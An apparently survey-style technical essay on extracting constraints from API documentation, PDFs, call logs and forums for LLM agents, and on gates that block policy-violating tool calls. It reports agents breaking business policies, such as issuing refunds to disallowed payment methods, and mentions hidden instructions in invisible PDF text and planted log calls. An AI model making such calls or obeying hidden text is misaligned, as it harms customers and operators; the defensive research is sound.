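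Ni and colleagues recommend generating only GET tools, because nobody reviews the others for safety. For the invoicing API, this would exclude refunds, exports and deletions, but it would keep `GET /invoices/{id}/remind`, which emails a customer. The automatic tests would send that email on every attempt, so an operator should run such tests against a test account.

Two other systems use trial calls in a similar way. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) had GPT-4o fill gaps in documentation using the results of real calls as evidence, so the model did not have to rely on an operation's name alone. The tool builder in *TxAgent* (2025), a system for reasoning about medical treatments, generates tools from API documentation and tests them with trial questions. People then assess the finished tools.

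#### Newer models reading manuals directly

Current models would probably miss fewer operations than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old, but their results still depend on how the manual is written. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs with and without the official documentation of two business systems. ServiceNow's API pages list everything the API can do but do not indicate which operation suits a common task. Agents that read them chose needlessly complicated methods and used much of their tool-call budget looking things up. The documentation helped with ERPNext, where each page covers one kind of record and how to create or manage it. For example, agents quickly found the unexpected names of some record types, which they could not have discovered from the schema.

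Conversion is still useful with a better model. An importer can read a sprawling reference manual once and write short descriptions organised by task, so the agent doesn't have to search the manual during every job. But every sentence the importer writes needs support in the manual.

### Getting the text out of a PDF

ToolFactory, Doc2Agent and SpeCrawler all started from web pages, so their error rates don't include errors from extracting text from PDFs. A PDF consists mainly of instructions for placing characters on a page. Many PDFs lack tags that mark headings, paragraphs and tables, so the extraction program has to guess the structure from the characters' positions.

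Reading order is the most basic guess. Suppose the invoicing guide has two columns:

```text
Refunds above 500 euros      Reminders go out
require a manager's          without further
approval.                    confirmation.
```

A program that reads straight across a two-column page can produce text like "Refunds above 500 euros Reminders go out require a manager's without further approval. confirmation." A language model can often recover the original sentences, but it can also produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, such as "Refunds go out without further approval," which would not look like an extraction error.

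Tables are harder to convert. Lazar and colleagues found that a standard program for reading tables repeatedly failed to identify the rows and columns of input tables even on web pages, where markup labels the cells. An untagged PDF has only characters and perhaps some lines. Suppose the guide's table of limits starts on page 14 with the headings "Operation", "Limit in euros" and "Approved by", and continues on page 15 without them. The importer may read the second half as a separate table, in which a row contains "Refund", "500" and "Manager" but nothing shows that 500 is in euros. Since the API counts in cents, the importer could then set the limit at 5 euros. If a cell containing "Manager" spans several rows, the importer may assign it only to the first row and leave the others without an approver.

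A PDF can also contain text that people cannot see, such as white letters on a white background, letters too small to read or text underneath a picture. Scanned pages often have an invisible text layer for searching, in which the scanning software may have misread 500 as 800. An attacker can also hide instructions to the model in invisible text. In either case, a person who reviews the guide on screen approves a different text from the one the importer extracted.

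An importer can avoid this by converting each page to an image and having a model read it. The model then receives what a reviewer sees, including the columns, but may misread a digit. It seems sensible to use both methods and compare the results. Where they differ, or where a rule contains an amount, somebody should check the original page, which takes a few seconds if the importer has kept the page number.

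### Learning from recorded calls

Sometimes an API has no manual, only a record of past calls. *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2025) tested how much a model can learn from such records. It used three simulated workplaces: an office (WorkBench), an online shop (τ-Bench) and a customer database (CRMArena). The examples came from successful runs by agents that had the original documentation. Each example contained the task, the earlier steps and one function call. New agents then had to complete different tasks without the documentation.

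With five examples per function, OpenAI's o3-mini completed these shares of the tasks:

| What the agent received | Office | Shop | Customer database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documentation | 24.2% | 78.6% | 72.1% |
| The examples themselves | 41.5% | 48.5% | 69.2% |
| Documentation written from the examples | 28.9% | 10.4% | 52.3% |
| The same documentation plus the example calls | 32.6% | 41.0% | 60.5% |

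The agent's high score in the office setting with raw examples probably overstates what it learned. Patel and colleagues point out that many tasks follow the same pattern, so an agent can copy an example and change the name. In the other two settings, the original documentation worked best. Turning examples into documentation lost information, and adding the bare calls restored some of it. GPT-4o did even worse with generated documentation on the customer database, completing 8.2 percent of tasks, compared with 84.5 percent with the original.

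The generated texts had errors that would matter to any importer. Models described inputs that did not exist and omitted inputs that the examples contained, even when the instructions warned against it. The researchers then had a program list every input in the examples and told the model to describe only those. As with SpeCrawler's name check, a few lines of ordinary code fixed a problem that written instructions alone had not, at least for most models. Mixtral still often left the inputs out.

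Examples also led the model to document optional inputs as required. Some office functions accept optional start and end times. The model listed these as required more often when it wrote documentation from many examples than from few, probably because so many of the examples included them.

In the shop, order numbers must begin with "#". Every successful call that used an order number included the "#", but none of the generated documentation mentioned this requirement. When an agent left out the "#", the service responded "Order not found", which doesn't indicate a formatting problem. The researchers also had a model write advice based on the results of agents' practice runs, and in two trials the advice was to remove the "#". Adding the correct rule by hand raised the success rate from 10 to 49 percent.

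Some of the examples contained mistakes. A run counted as successful if it left the simulated office in the right state, so it could include an email to a nonexistent address before one to the right person. Logs from a real company will contain many such mistakes, and possibly calls that somebody planted.

Suppose the wholesaler gives an importer a log of 200 refunds, all with `amount_cents` and all below 500 euros. The log doesn't show whether larger refunds are forbidden or just rare. It also doesn't show that `full` exists, or that the service rejects it in combination with `amount_cents`. If the log also contains a refund of 600 euros that a manager approved by telephone, it wrongly suggests that such refunds need no approval, because it records the successful call but not the approval. Successful examples show that certain calls were possible at the time, but prohibitions have to come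 from another source.

### Borrowing facts from other sources

When the official documentation has gaps, an importer might fill them using forum posts. *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (Kou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoDoc, which writes documentation from Stack Overflow posts. AutoDoc covers programming libraries such as those of Java and Android, but the method would be much the same for web services.

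For each of seven kinds of information, such as what a function does or how fast it is, AutoDoc retrieves ten posts. GPT-4o extracts the relevant statements, checks each against the post it came from, and merges them into one document without repetitions. In a test on 48 APIs, 96.2 percent of the statements were correct, and about a third of the correct ones did not appear in the official documentation. Without any posts, GPT-4o got 90 to 93 percent right but mostly repeated the official documentation.

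Of the 38 wrong statements, five came from wrong posts, 14 came from the model misreading a correct post, and 19 had no source at all. One of those 19 described a `delete()` function for a Java list that doesn't have one. When AutoDoc found no suitable post for a section, the step that merges the statements filled it from the model's memory. This happened more with obscure APIs, for which accuracy was 91.1 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for popular ones. An invoicing service with a few hundred customers would be far more obscure than anything in Java.

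Merging also erased the links between statements and posts. In a small user study, two of the 12 participants asked to see the original posts, and AutoDoc couldn't provide them. Keeping the links would have automatically exposed the 19 statements without a source, and comparing statements with their cited posts could have revealed the 14 misreadings. Only the five errors copied from incorrect posts would have needed a test or another source.

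Forums cannot fill every gap, however. A forum user might know that refunds sometimes take 35 seconds, but not which of the wholesaler's managers is allowed to approve one. Because anyone can post, an importer should also keep claims from forums separate from the vendor's own statements.

### A source for every statement

The importer can avoid AutoDoc's problem by storing a pointer with each statement as it extracts it. For the approval rule in the invoicing guide, the record might be:

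```json
{
  "operation": "createRefund",
  "claim": "Refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval",
  "status": "stated",
  "source": {
    "file": "billing-guide.pdf",
    "file_hash": "(fingerprint of this exact file)",
    "page": 14,
    "sentence": 3,
    "quote": "Refunds above 500 euros require a manager's approval."
  }
}
```

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if the file changes. Vendors revise their guides, so without the fingerprint a reference to "page 14" would soon point to the wrong page.

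A program can check whether the quotation occurs on that page and reject the record if it doesn't. This catches invented quotations but not misread ones, so a person or a second model still has to compare the claim with the quotation. A correct quotation may still be incomplete. For example, if page 31 exempts refunds for cancelled orders, the record above is too strict. The reviewer should therefore see the surrounding paragraph and any other passages about refunds, which the importer can find by searching for the operation's name.

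Whatever the documents leave open should get a record as well:

| Question about `createRefund` | Answer | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a call contain both `amount_cents` and `full`? | No | Stated | Description in the OpenAPI file |
| Who approves refunds above 500 euros? | A manager | Stated | Guide, page 14, sentence 3 |
| What happens if a call contains neither input? | | Unknown | Nothing in the file or the guide |
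| Does repeating a call refund the customer twice? | | Unknown | Nothing in the file or the guide |
| Is there a daily limit? | | Unknown | Nothing in the file or the guide |

If the importer left these questions out, a later program might treat a missing daily limit as "no limit", or retry a refund after a timeout because nothing in the record advised against it. If the importer marks them "unknown" instead, the executor can refuse to repeat the call and the operator can ask the vendor. A model's guess may still help decide what to ask, but it should have a third status, "inferred", so that nobody mistakes it for a sentence in the guide.

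## Constraints that API documentation can supply

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to refund 500 euros. The invoicing API takes amounts in cents, so `amount_cents` should be 50000. If the model converts the amount twice, it sends 5000000, which is 50,000 euros. The value is still a whole number, as the schema requires, and the service will probably refund it if the customer once paid that much. The call meets every validity constraint in the documentation but breaks a safety constraint, because no manager approved the refund.

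API documentation contains mostly validity constraints. Vendors have a practical reason to document these, since a rejected request can turn into a support ticket. They have less reason to document which calls would succeed but shouldn't be made, and often they can't, because that depends on the customer's business. For example, one wholesaler may let any clerk refund 2,000 euros, while another may let nobody do it.

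Existing tool descriptions are consistent with this. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found explicit security guidance in 7 percent of tool descriptions and 1.83 percent of input descriptions. The study is about attacks in which untrusted input reaches a dangerous function, so it may not have counted business rules such as the manager's approval, but there is little reason to expect those to be much more common.

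An importer can still learn a fair amount about a single call:

| Kind of constraint | Example | Where it usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| Type, range, format or allowed values of an input | `amount_cents` is a whole number | Schema |
| Dependency between inputs | `amount_cents` or `full=true`, never both | Description |
| Login scope | A refund needs a key with the right to make refunds | `security` field |
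| Rate limit | At most 60 requests a minute | Guide or error message |
| Whether the call changes anything | A reminder sends an email | Method, description or label |
| Whether someone can undo or safely repeat the call | No operation restores a deleted customer | Often nowhere |

Rules about call order, account state or somebody's approval are harder, because they depend on facts that the call itself doesn't contain.

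### Limits on a single input

The schema supplies the most reliable constraints, and a program can read them without a language model. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulation environment that checks each tool call against the OpenAPI schema before running it. The checker rejects a call if a required input is missing, an input has the wrong type, a number is out of bounds, or a string has the wrong length or pattern. It also rejects calls with values outside a fixed list or inputs the schema doesn't define.

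The check for undefined inputs has some safety value. *Automated Black-box Testing of Mass Assignment Vulnerabilities in RESTful APIs* (2023) deals with services that let callers set fields only the service should control. In its example API, a user record includes a field called `admin`. If such a service accepted `admin: true` in a request to update a user's email address, an agent could make that user an administrator by adding an undocumented field. A checker that rejects undefined inputs would block this request.

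In the invoicing file, `amount_cents` has a type but no bounds, so -500 and 5000000 both pass. Two more lines would catch both:

```yaml
amount_cents:
  type: integer
  minimum: 1
  maximum: 50000
```

This maximum only approximates the guide's 500-euro rule. It blocks larger refunds even when a manager has approved them, and it doesn't limit `full=true`, which refunds a 600-euro invoice without any amount in the call. To apply the rule to full refunds, a program would have to look up the invoice first.

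### Dependencies between inputs

The refund operation's description is "Send either amount_cents or full=true, never both." Let A stand for "the call contains `amount_cents`" and F for "the call contains `full` with the value true". The rule is then:

(A ∨ F) ∧ ¬(A ∧ F)

In words, at least one of A and F holds, and they don't both hold. For the possible calls, this gives:

| Inputs besides `id` | A | F | Result |
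|---|---|---|---|
| `amount_cents=12500` | true | false | allowed |
| `full=true` | false | true | allowed |
| `amount_cents=12500`, `full=true` | true | true | refused |
| none | false | false | refused |
| `amount_cents=12500`, `full=false` | true | false | allowed |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Models often fill in every input they see, so a call with an amount and `full=false` is quite likely. An importer that defined F as "the call contains `full`", with any value, would refuse this harmless call.

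*Specification and Automated Analysis of Inter-Parameter Dependencies in Web APIs* (2020) introduced IDL, a small language for such rules that makes this distinction. An input's name alone is true if the call contains that input, while a comparison is true only if the input also has the right value. The refund rule becomes `OnlyOne(amount_cents, full==true)`. IDL covers seven types of dependency that the researchers had found in real APIs, including "only one" and "all or none", which requires a caller to supply either all of a set of inputs or none of them.

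Some dependencies are conditional. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) gives the example of a network API that requires `NextHopId` only when `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". An importer that can only mark parameters as required or optional cannot express this rule. If it marks `NextHopId` as required, the model has to invent an identifier for calls that don't need one, and if it marks it as optional, some calls will fail.

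### Extracting rules from descriptions

Researchers in software testing worked on this problem before agents were common, because a testing program also needs to know which inputs a service accepts. NLP2REST, one of the older programs, finds rules by looking for keywords in the descriptions. It can then send requests to the live service and use the responses to discard rules that seem wrong.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve REST API Testing*, Kim, Stennett and colleagues (2023) replaced the keywords with a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their system, RESTGPT, is different from RestGPT, an agent that Song and colleagues introduced the same year. In one example, a US government API for bank data has an input called `sort_order`, whose formal type is text. Its description mentions ascending (ASC) and descending (DESC) order but has no keyword such as "allowed values", so NLP2REST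 missed the two values. RESTGPT found them.

The test used nine services whose descriptions contain 333 rules. Precision is the share of extracted rules that are correct, and recall is the share of the 333 that the program found:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP2REST without live requests | 312 | 314 | 21 | 50% | 94% |
| NLP2REST with live requests | 304 | 79 | 29 | 79% | 91% |
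| RESTGPT | 306 | 9 | 27 | 97% | 92% |

The model invented far fewer rules, but it found slightly fewer real ones than the keyword program did without live requests. Its recall on YouTube's API was only 75 percent. The 333 rules also include types, formats and example values, so the table doesn't show how well either program handles dependencies like the one between `amount_cents` and `full`.

Kim and colleagues instructed the model to read each description "in the least constraining way" and to output nothing if the wording is not definite. Both instructions make sense for testing, where a rule that is too loose only wastes some requests, but they would be wrong for safety. If the guide's wording were "refunds above 500 euros normally need a manager's approval", the model might drop the rule because of the word "normally". An importer that extracts safety constraints should keep the uncertain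 ones and send them to a person.

The second problem arises when a program checks extracted rules against live responses and discards every rule the service doesn't enforce. The service pays a 600-euro refund without a manager's approval, so the program would discard the approval rule as an extraction error. This method can test a validity constraint, but the service accepting a request doesn't show whether a safety constraint is correct.

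#### More recent figures

Recent figures come from related tasks, so they don't directly show how much better a current model would do on the same descriptions. *OOPS* (2026) presents a system that writes OpenAPI files from a service's source code. For constraints on inputs, it reached an average precision of 92.3 percent and recall of 92.8 percent on 12 APIs. Both are close to RESTGPT's results, but the APIs and the model's inputs differed. Source code has the advantage of containing the checks the service really performs, but it cannot contain the 500-euro rule, because this service doesn't check it. Operators also rarely have the vendor's code.

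*Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) uses an LLM to extract specifications from the documentation of programming libraries rather than web services. The model received the text and the function's signature, a formal list of inputs that serves much the same purpose as an OpenAPI schema. With both, 1.2 percent of the extracted specifications failed a check against the signature, compared with 15.4 percent with the text alone. With the signature alone, almost all passed, but they contained no relationships between inputs, because only the text describes those. Importers should probably give the model both the schema and the prose.

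*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) restricts a model's output while it writes a call, so that the call obeys the constraints in the OpenAPI file's formal fields. It leaves constraints in descriptions to future work. *SATORI* (2025) infers rules from the specification, but these apply to the fields in the service's response, so they could reveal a faulty refund only after the money had been sent.

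### Login scopes and rate limits

Many services use OAuth, a login standard in which a key carries named permissions called scopes. An OpenAPI file can list the scopes each operation needs. The marking scheme for OpenAPI files in *DevBots can co-design APIs* (2023) gives credit for two scopes, one for queries and one for all other requests.

Scopes are the only part of a vendor's documentation that can help an operator turn a safety constraint into a validity constraint. An operator that doesn't want an agent to make refunds can issue a key without the refund scope, and the service will reject any refund call the model outputs. How well this works depends on how the vendor defines the scopes. If the invoicing service counted every GET operation as a query, an agent with a query-only key could still email customers through `GET /invoices/{id}/remind`. The invoicing file lists a login key but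 no scopes, so the operator has to ask whether keys with fewer rights exist.

OpenAPI has no standard field for rate limits. Vendors describe them in a guide, or callers discover them when the service returns status code 429, "too many requests". A rate limit mainly protects the service. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, an agent stuck in a loop could still pay 60 refunds in the first minute.

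Limits that protect money can be documented far from the API specification. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated businesses with realistic records to test whether AI systems can build customer-service agents. In its simulated bank, a tool that credits a customer's account works once per account in a conversation, and then not again for 14 days. The definitive source for this rule is a chat thread with 40 replies, in which one employee blames a software release and another insists that the tool resets overnight before someone pins the correct answer. An importer that read only the first few replies would import the wrong rule, and one that read only the API specification might miss the rule entirely.

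### Does GET mean read-only?

Few specifications have a field for whether a call changes anything, so importers infer it from the HTTP method. The HTTP standard defines GET, HEAD and OPTIONS as "safe", meaning that the caller isn't asking for a change. It also defines PUT and DELETE as idempotent, meaning that repeating the request has no further intended effect. POST is defined as neither safe nor idempotent. Docker's read-only label follows the standard's definition of safe methods.

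For the invoicing API, the methods lead to these guesses:

| Operation | Guess from the method | What the call does |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /invoices` | Reads only, safe to repeat | Reads only |
| `GET /invoices/{id}/remind` | Reads only, safe to repeat | Emails the customer every time |
| `POST /invoices/{id}/refunds` | Changes something, may be unsafe to repeat | Pays out money |
| `DELETE /customers/{id}` | Changes something, safe to repeat | Deletes the customer, and a repeat finds nobody to delete |
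| `POST /exports` | Changes something, may be unsafe to repeat | Sends data to an outside address |

Four of the five guesses are correct, though incomplete. The guess for the reminder is wrong and could lead a host to retry after an error, so a customer could get three reminders for one invoice because the email server was slow.

The rule can also mistake a read-only operation for a change. In the sample API contract that Shi and colleagues show, the operation for finding a customer is a POST, although it changes nothing. Treating it as a change only adds an unnecessary confirmation, so that error is acceptable. Labelling an operation read-only needs more evidence. An importer could require that the method is GET and that nothing in the name, the description or the guide suggests an effect. The word "remind" in the path would then be enough to withhold the label. If the name gives no such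 hint and the summary is misleading, a sentence in the guide may be the only clear warning.

HTTP methods can yield more detailed rules than "read-only". *Systematic API Testing Through Model Checking and Executable Contracts* (2026) uses the usual meanings of creating, reading, updating and deleting to generate conditions that should hold before and after each call. For an operation that adds a player to a tournament service, looking up the player should return "not found" before the call and succeed after it. Similarly, the customer should exist before a call to `DELETE /customers/{id}` and not afterwards. But this approach generally can't produce rules specific to an application, such as one linking tournament enrolments to registered players. People have to add those by hand, including the 500-euro rule, because POST doesn't imply anything about a manager.

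### The four MCP annotations

A vendor can avoid the guesswork by declaring what a tool does. MCP has had four annotations for this purpose since March 2025. Each is true or false, and each is a hint that the protocol doesn't enforce. The defaults below, from the 2025 versions of MCP's schema, apply when a server leaves an annotation out:

| Annotation | Meaning of "true" | Default | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
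| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | false | `GET /invoices` |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, and doesn't only add to them | true | `DELETE /customers/{id}` |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect | false | `DELETE /customers/{id}` |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties | true | `POST /exports` |

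`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only to tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are cautious, so a tool without annotations is treated as one that may change or destroy things, have further effects when repeated, and reach outside parties.

The word "destructive" is narrower here than an operator might expect. A refund adds a payment and a reminder adds an email. Neither deletes or overwrites anything, so the vendor could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false for both, but that wouldn't mean they are safe to run unattended. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) uses a definition closer to what an operator cares about, counting a tool as destructive if it deletes, overwrites, sends, publishes, pays, transfers or runs arbitrary commands, and the effect is outside the conversation and hard to undo. By this definition, all five operations except `GET /invoices` are destructive.

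### A census of 98,291 tools

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, measured how servers use the four annotations. On 27 July 2026, they copied the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 different servers. About half, 9,234, had an address that a program could contact over the network. They asked each of these for its list of tools, without calling any, and 4,838 servers returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291.

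A single publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 44,227 of them, or 45 percent. All of its tools have all four annotations. The results look quite different without it:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| `destructiveHint` set, but the tool is labelled read-only | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` set, and it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
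| Labelled destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The `destructiveHint` field, which indicates whether a tool is destructive, is present in 65.8 percent of tools. About four fifths of those tools are also marked read-only, which makes the field meaningless. Only 12.9 percent of all tools have a `destructiveHint` that a host can use.

A field may also be there because of a template. The most common combination (read-only, not destructive, idempotent, open-world) covers 39.9 percent of all tools but only 7.3 percent once Pipeworx is left out. The label may be correct for every one of those tools, but its presence isn't evidence that somebody assessed the tool. Some annotations do seem to reflect real choices, since 76.7 percent of the servers that have several tools and use annotations use more than one combination.

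The 3.1 percent figure is hard to interpret. Many servers in the registry may offer little besides searches. Some vendors may have set `destructiveHint` to false for tools that send messages or move money, which MCP's narrow definition allows. Another 26 percent of tools have no annotations, so MCP's defaults class them as potentially destructive. A host that follows these defaults would therefore count at least eight times as many destructive tools as vendors have labelled. How much that bothers users depends on how the host uses the labels.

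Annotation rates also vary with the sample. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* found annotations on 325 of its 1,856 tools, or 17.5 percent, far below the census figure even when Pipeworx is excluded from the census. An importer will likely encounter many tools without annotations.

### Undoing and repeating a call

Even correct annotations leave out information an agent needs after a failure. Suppose the refund call times out, and the executor doesn't know whether the service paid. If it sends the call again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the refund went through, the customer may be left without the money. If it tries to reverse the refund by charging the customer, it may charge someone who never received it. Trofimov and Novikov describe these as three separate failures, all caused by the caller having to act without knowing the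 outcome.

A service can prevent duplicate payments by accepting an idempotency key, a unique code that the caller sends with the request. If the same code arrives twice, the service pays once and returns the original result. A service can also provide an operation that reports whether an earlier request succeeded. The tool annotations have no field for either mechanism. `idempotentHint` can indicate that repeating a call is safe, but not how to make an unsafe operation repeatable. A tool can accept a key as an input, but the importer then has to infer the input's purpose from its name and description.

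A specification is even less likely to include whether a call can be undone. An importer can look for an operation that reverses the call. The invoicing file has no operation for restoring a customer or recalling an export, so the importer can reasonably infer that the agent can't undo these calls through the API. The vendor's support staff may still be able to restore a customer from a backup.

An operation that reverses another may also come too late. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. Similarly, an apology doesn't undo a mistaken reminder if the customer has already paid the invoice a second time. Tools that send things to people should usually be treated as irreversible, even if the API has an operation named `cancel`.

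### Richer declarations

OpenAPI lets anyone add fields whose names start with `x-`. OpenAI has used this for custom versions of ChatGPT that call outside APIs. Their creators can add the field `x-openai-isConsequential` to an operation. Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* describes this field as a safeguard that puts the user in control, although the confirmation it triggers gives a poor idea of what the action will do.

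"Consequential" suits the invoicing API better than "destructive" because it clearly covers refunds and reminders. But it is still a yes-or-no label that someone has to set for every operation. An importer that set it from the HTTP method would mark the reminder as inconsequential. A single value per operation also can't distinguish a refund of 5 euros from one of 5,000.

The sample contract from Shi and colleagues answers three separate questions for each operation. Two of its entries look like this:

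| Field | Find a customer (POST) | Cancel an order (POST) |
|---|---|---|
| `x-api-mutates-state` | `false` | `true` |
| `x-api-idempotency` | `safe` | `not_guaranteed` |
| `x-api-automatic-retries` | `allowed` | `forbidden` |

Both operations are POSTs, so a guess based on the HTTP method would be the same for both. The last field is the most useful to an executor because its instruction can be implemented in a few lines of code. If a cancellation times out, the executor reports that the outcome is unknown and doesn't try again. The cancellation may have succeeded, since some versions of the API in the benchmark carry out a change and then return a timeout error.

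The contract is part of a benchmark, so it shows what a vendor could write, not what vendors usually write. These three fields also don't specify whether the shop can reinstate a cancelled order or who may cancel one. As with any declaration, someone still has to check whether the contract is accurate.

### The constraints of the invoicing API

The table below lists the constraints an importer could record for the five operations, each marked as stated, inferred or unknown, like the importer's other records. The documents contain four of the seven validity constraints but only two of the nine safety constraints, both in the PDF guide. The service is invented, so the exact numbers mean little, but an operator can make a similar table for a real API and ask the vendor or a manager about the unknown rows.

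| Operation | Constraint | Kind | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The call contains an `id`, as text | Validity | Stated | Schema |
| Refund | `amount_cents` is a whole number | Validity | Stated | Schema |
| Refund | `amount_cents` is above zero | Validity | Inferred | Meaning of "refund" |
| Refund | Exactly one of `amount_cents` and `full=true` | Validity | Stated | Description |
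| Refund | No more than the customer paid | Safety | Inferred | Meaning of "refund"; the service may not check |
| Refund | A manager approves amounts above 500 euros | Safety | Stated | Guide, page 14 |
| Refund | Whether the executor may repeat a call after a timeout | Safety | Unknown | No idempotency key in the file |
| List invoices | Changes nothing | Safety | Inferred | GET method |
| Remind | Sends an email, so it is not read-only | Safety | Stated | Guide, against the GET method |
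| Remind | How many reminders a customer may get | Safety | Unknown | Nothing in the file or the guide |
| Delete customer | The agent cannot undo it | Safety | Inferred | No operation restores a customer |
| Delete customer | Which customers the agent may delete | Safety | Unknown | Nothing in the file or the guide |
| Export | Which addresses may receive data | Safety | Unknown | The call can contain any address |
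| All | The call includes a login key | Validity | Stated | `security` field |
| All | Which scopes the key needs | Validity | Unknown | The file names none |
| All | How many requests a minute the service accepts | Validity | Unknown | Nothing in the file or the guide |

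## Turning written rules into enforced checks

The guide to the invoicing API requires a manager's approval for refunds above 500 euros, but the service pays them without it. The simplest remedy is to copy the rule into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the clerk's request. This often works, but the rule is only one of many sentences that influence the model's output. If the model still outputs a call for an unapproved 600-euro refund, the executor sends it.

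Models break such rules often enough to matter. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an agent built on Gemma 4, a small open model with 26 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs with written policies. The agent broke the airline policy in 66.3 percent of the tool calls that changed data, and the shop policy in 30.8 percent.

Larger models do better, but they still make expensive mistakes. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a shop policy that allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, the model tried to send it there. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least one rule in 9 of 50 airline tasks. Newer models probably break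 fewer rules, but an operator who relies on the prompt finds out about a wrong payment only after it has been made.

A gate is a check outside the model that allows, refuses or holds a tool call before it runs. It sits in front of the executor:

```python
def gated_execute(tool_name, args, facts):
    decision = check(tool_name, args, facts)
    if decision.allowed:
        return execute(tool_name, args)
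    return tool_error(decision.reason)
```

The model can still output a call for a 600-euro refund, but the gate blocks it before it reaches the service. The model receives the reason for the block as a tool result and can ask the clerk to get approval. This only works if every call to the service passes through the gate, including calls from any tool that can send arbitrary web requests.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping such checks independent of the agent. A second model that screens calls makes mistakes less likely, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The paper proposes four kinds of rules, tested only on a small formal model of a calendar agent. One kind blocks a call, another allows it without asking the user, and a third asks the user to confirm it. The fourth requires a call, such as emailing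 every participant after the agent moves a meeting. A simple gate can't enforce this kind because it acts only when a call arrives.

### Contracts for single calls and rules for sequences

He and colleagues call the limits on a single tool its contract. For a tool *a*, the contract is a pair (P, Q). The precondition P is a condition on the inputs, and the postcondition Q is a condition on the inputs and outputs together. For the refund operation, they could be:

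- P: the call contains exactly one of `amount_cents` and `full=true`, and any amount is at least 1.
- Q: the response contains a refund number, and if the call contained an amount, the service refunded that amount.

Most single-call constraints in API documentation can be written into the precondition, P. The gate tests P before the call and the postcondition, Q, after it. If Q fails, Soteria, the system built by He and colleagues, stops the whole run, because the contract was wrong about the tool and later checks depend on that contract. By then the call has already taken effect, for example by sending a refund, so a postcondition can only prevent further damage.

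A manager's approval doesn't fit into this contract because it happens before the call and isn't one of the inputs. The gate therefore needs rules over the trace, which is the list of calls so far with their inputs and results. Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, has a small language for such rules. In their main example, a shop's agent has to identify the customer before doing anything else. In plain words, the rule for reading an order is:

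```text
before get_order_details(order):
    an earlier lookup by email found a customer
    and the order exists
    and that customer owns the order
```

Without the last line, a person could identify themselves correctly and then read somebody else's order. The owner's name isn't in the call, so Agent-C lets a rule look it up in the shop's records. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C has the model write a different call. It can correct open models partway through a call, but commercial models have to produce the whole call again.

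AgentSpec, an earlier gate, uses rules that each consist of a trigger, a condition and an action. On average, open models followed the policies in 37.8 percent of cases without a gate, 82.3 percent with AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues point out that rules in systems like AgentSpec can't refer to the state of the tools, such as who owns an order, so these systems can't enforce policies that depend on it.

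#### Checking a whole plan in advance

Soteria can also handle rules that require a later call. Before the agent acts, a model writes a plan as a small program, and an automated prover checks every path through it. One benchmark requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can't force the agent to do this, but the prover can reject a plan that leaves it out.

The model that carries out the plan can still deviate from it. When He and colleagues ran checked plans without a gate, GPT-5.4-mini kept all the rules in 80 percent of airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 58 percent. With the gate, none of the four models they tested broke a rule in any of the 207 tasks across three benchmarks.

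The perfect score counts violations of the same formal rules that Soteria's gate enforces, so it shows that the gate works, but not that the rules match the written policy. A model drafted the rules, people corrected them in a few hours per benchmark, and the team found more wrong and missing rules while auditing the results. The success rates are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4 percent of the shop tasks without a violation when it used Soteria, and 46.5 percent when it didn't. A blocked agent can consult the plan for another way to finish. The planning raised the cost per task from 37 to 64 cents.

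### NOMOS: from a policy document to a gate

Writing formal rules by hand is slow, and rules drafted by a model contain errors. NOMOS, from the company Corners, looks for these errors with a few simple checks instead of a prover.

Some work by hand comes first. For each field of business, a person lists the conditions the gate can test, such as "the user has not confirmed" or "the ticket is basic economy", and writes the code that tests them. Two tables go with the list. One gives the tools that can change a condition, for example the lookup tools that identify a customer. The other gives the inputs each condition reads. NOMOS also needs the policy document, the tool schemas and a list of the tools that change data. It then works in four steps:

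1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from the list and names the tools it applies to. It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that most of the runs agree on.
3. A program checks whether each rule can work, and repairs or rejects it.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of all changes.

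In the second step, the model can only write rules of the form "block when this condition holds". An earlier version let the model phrase rules freely, and some came out reversed and blocked exactly the permitted calls.

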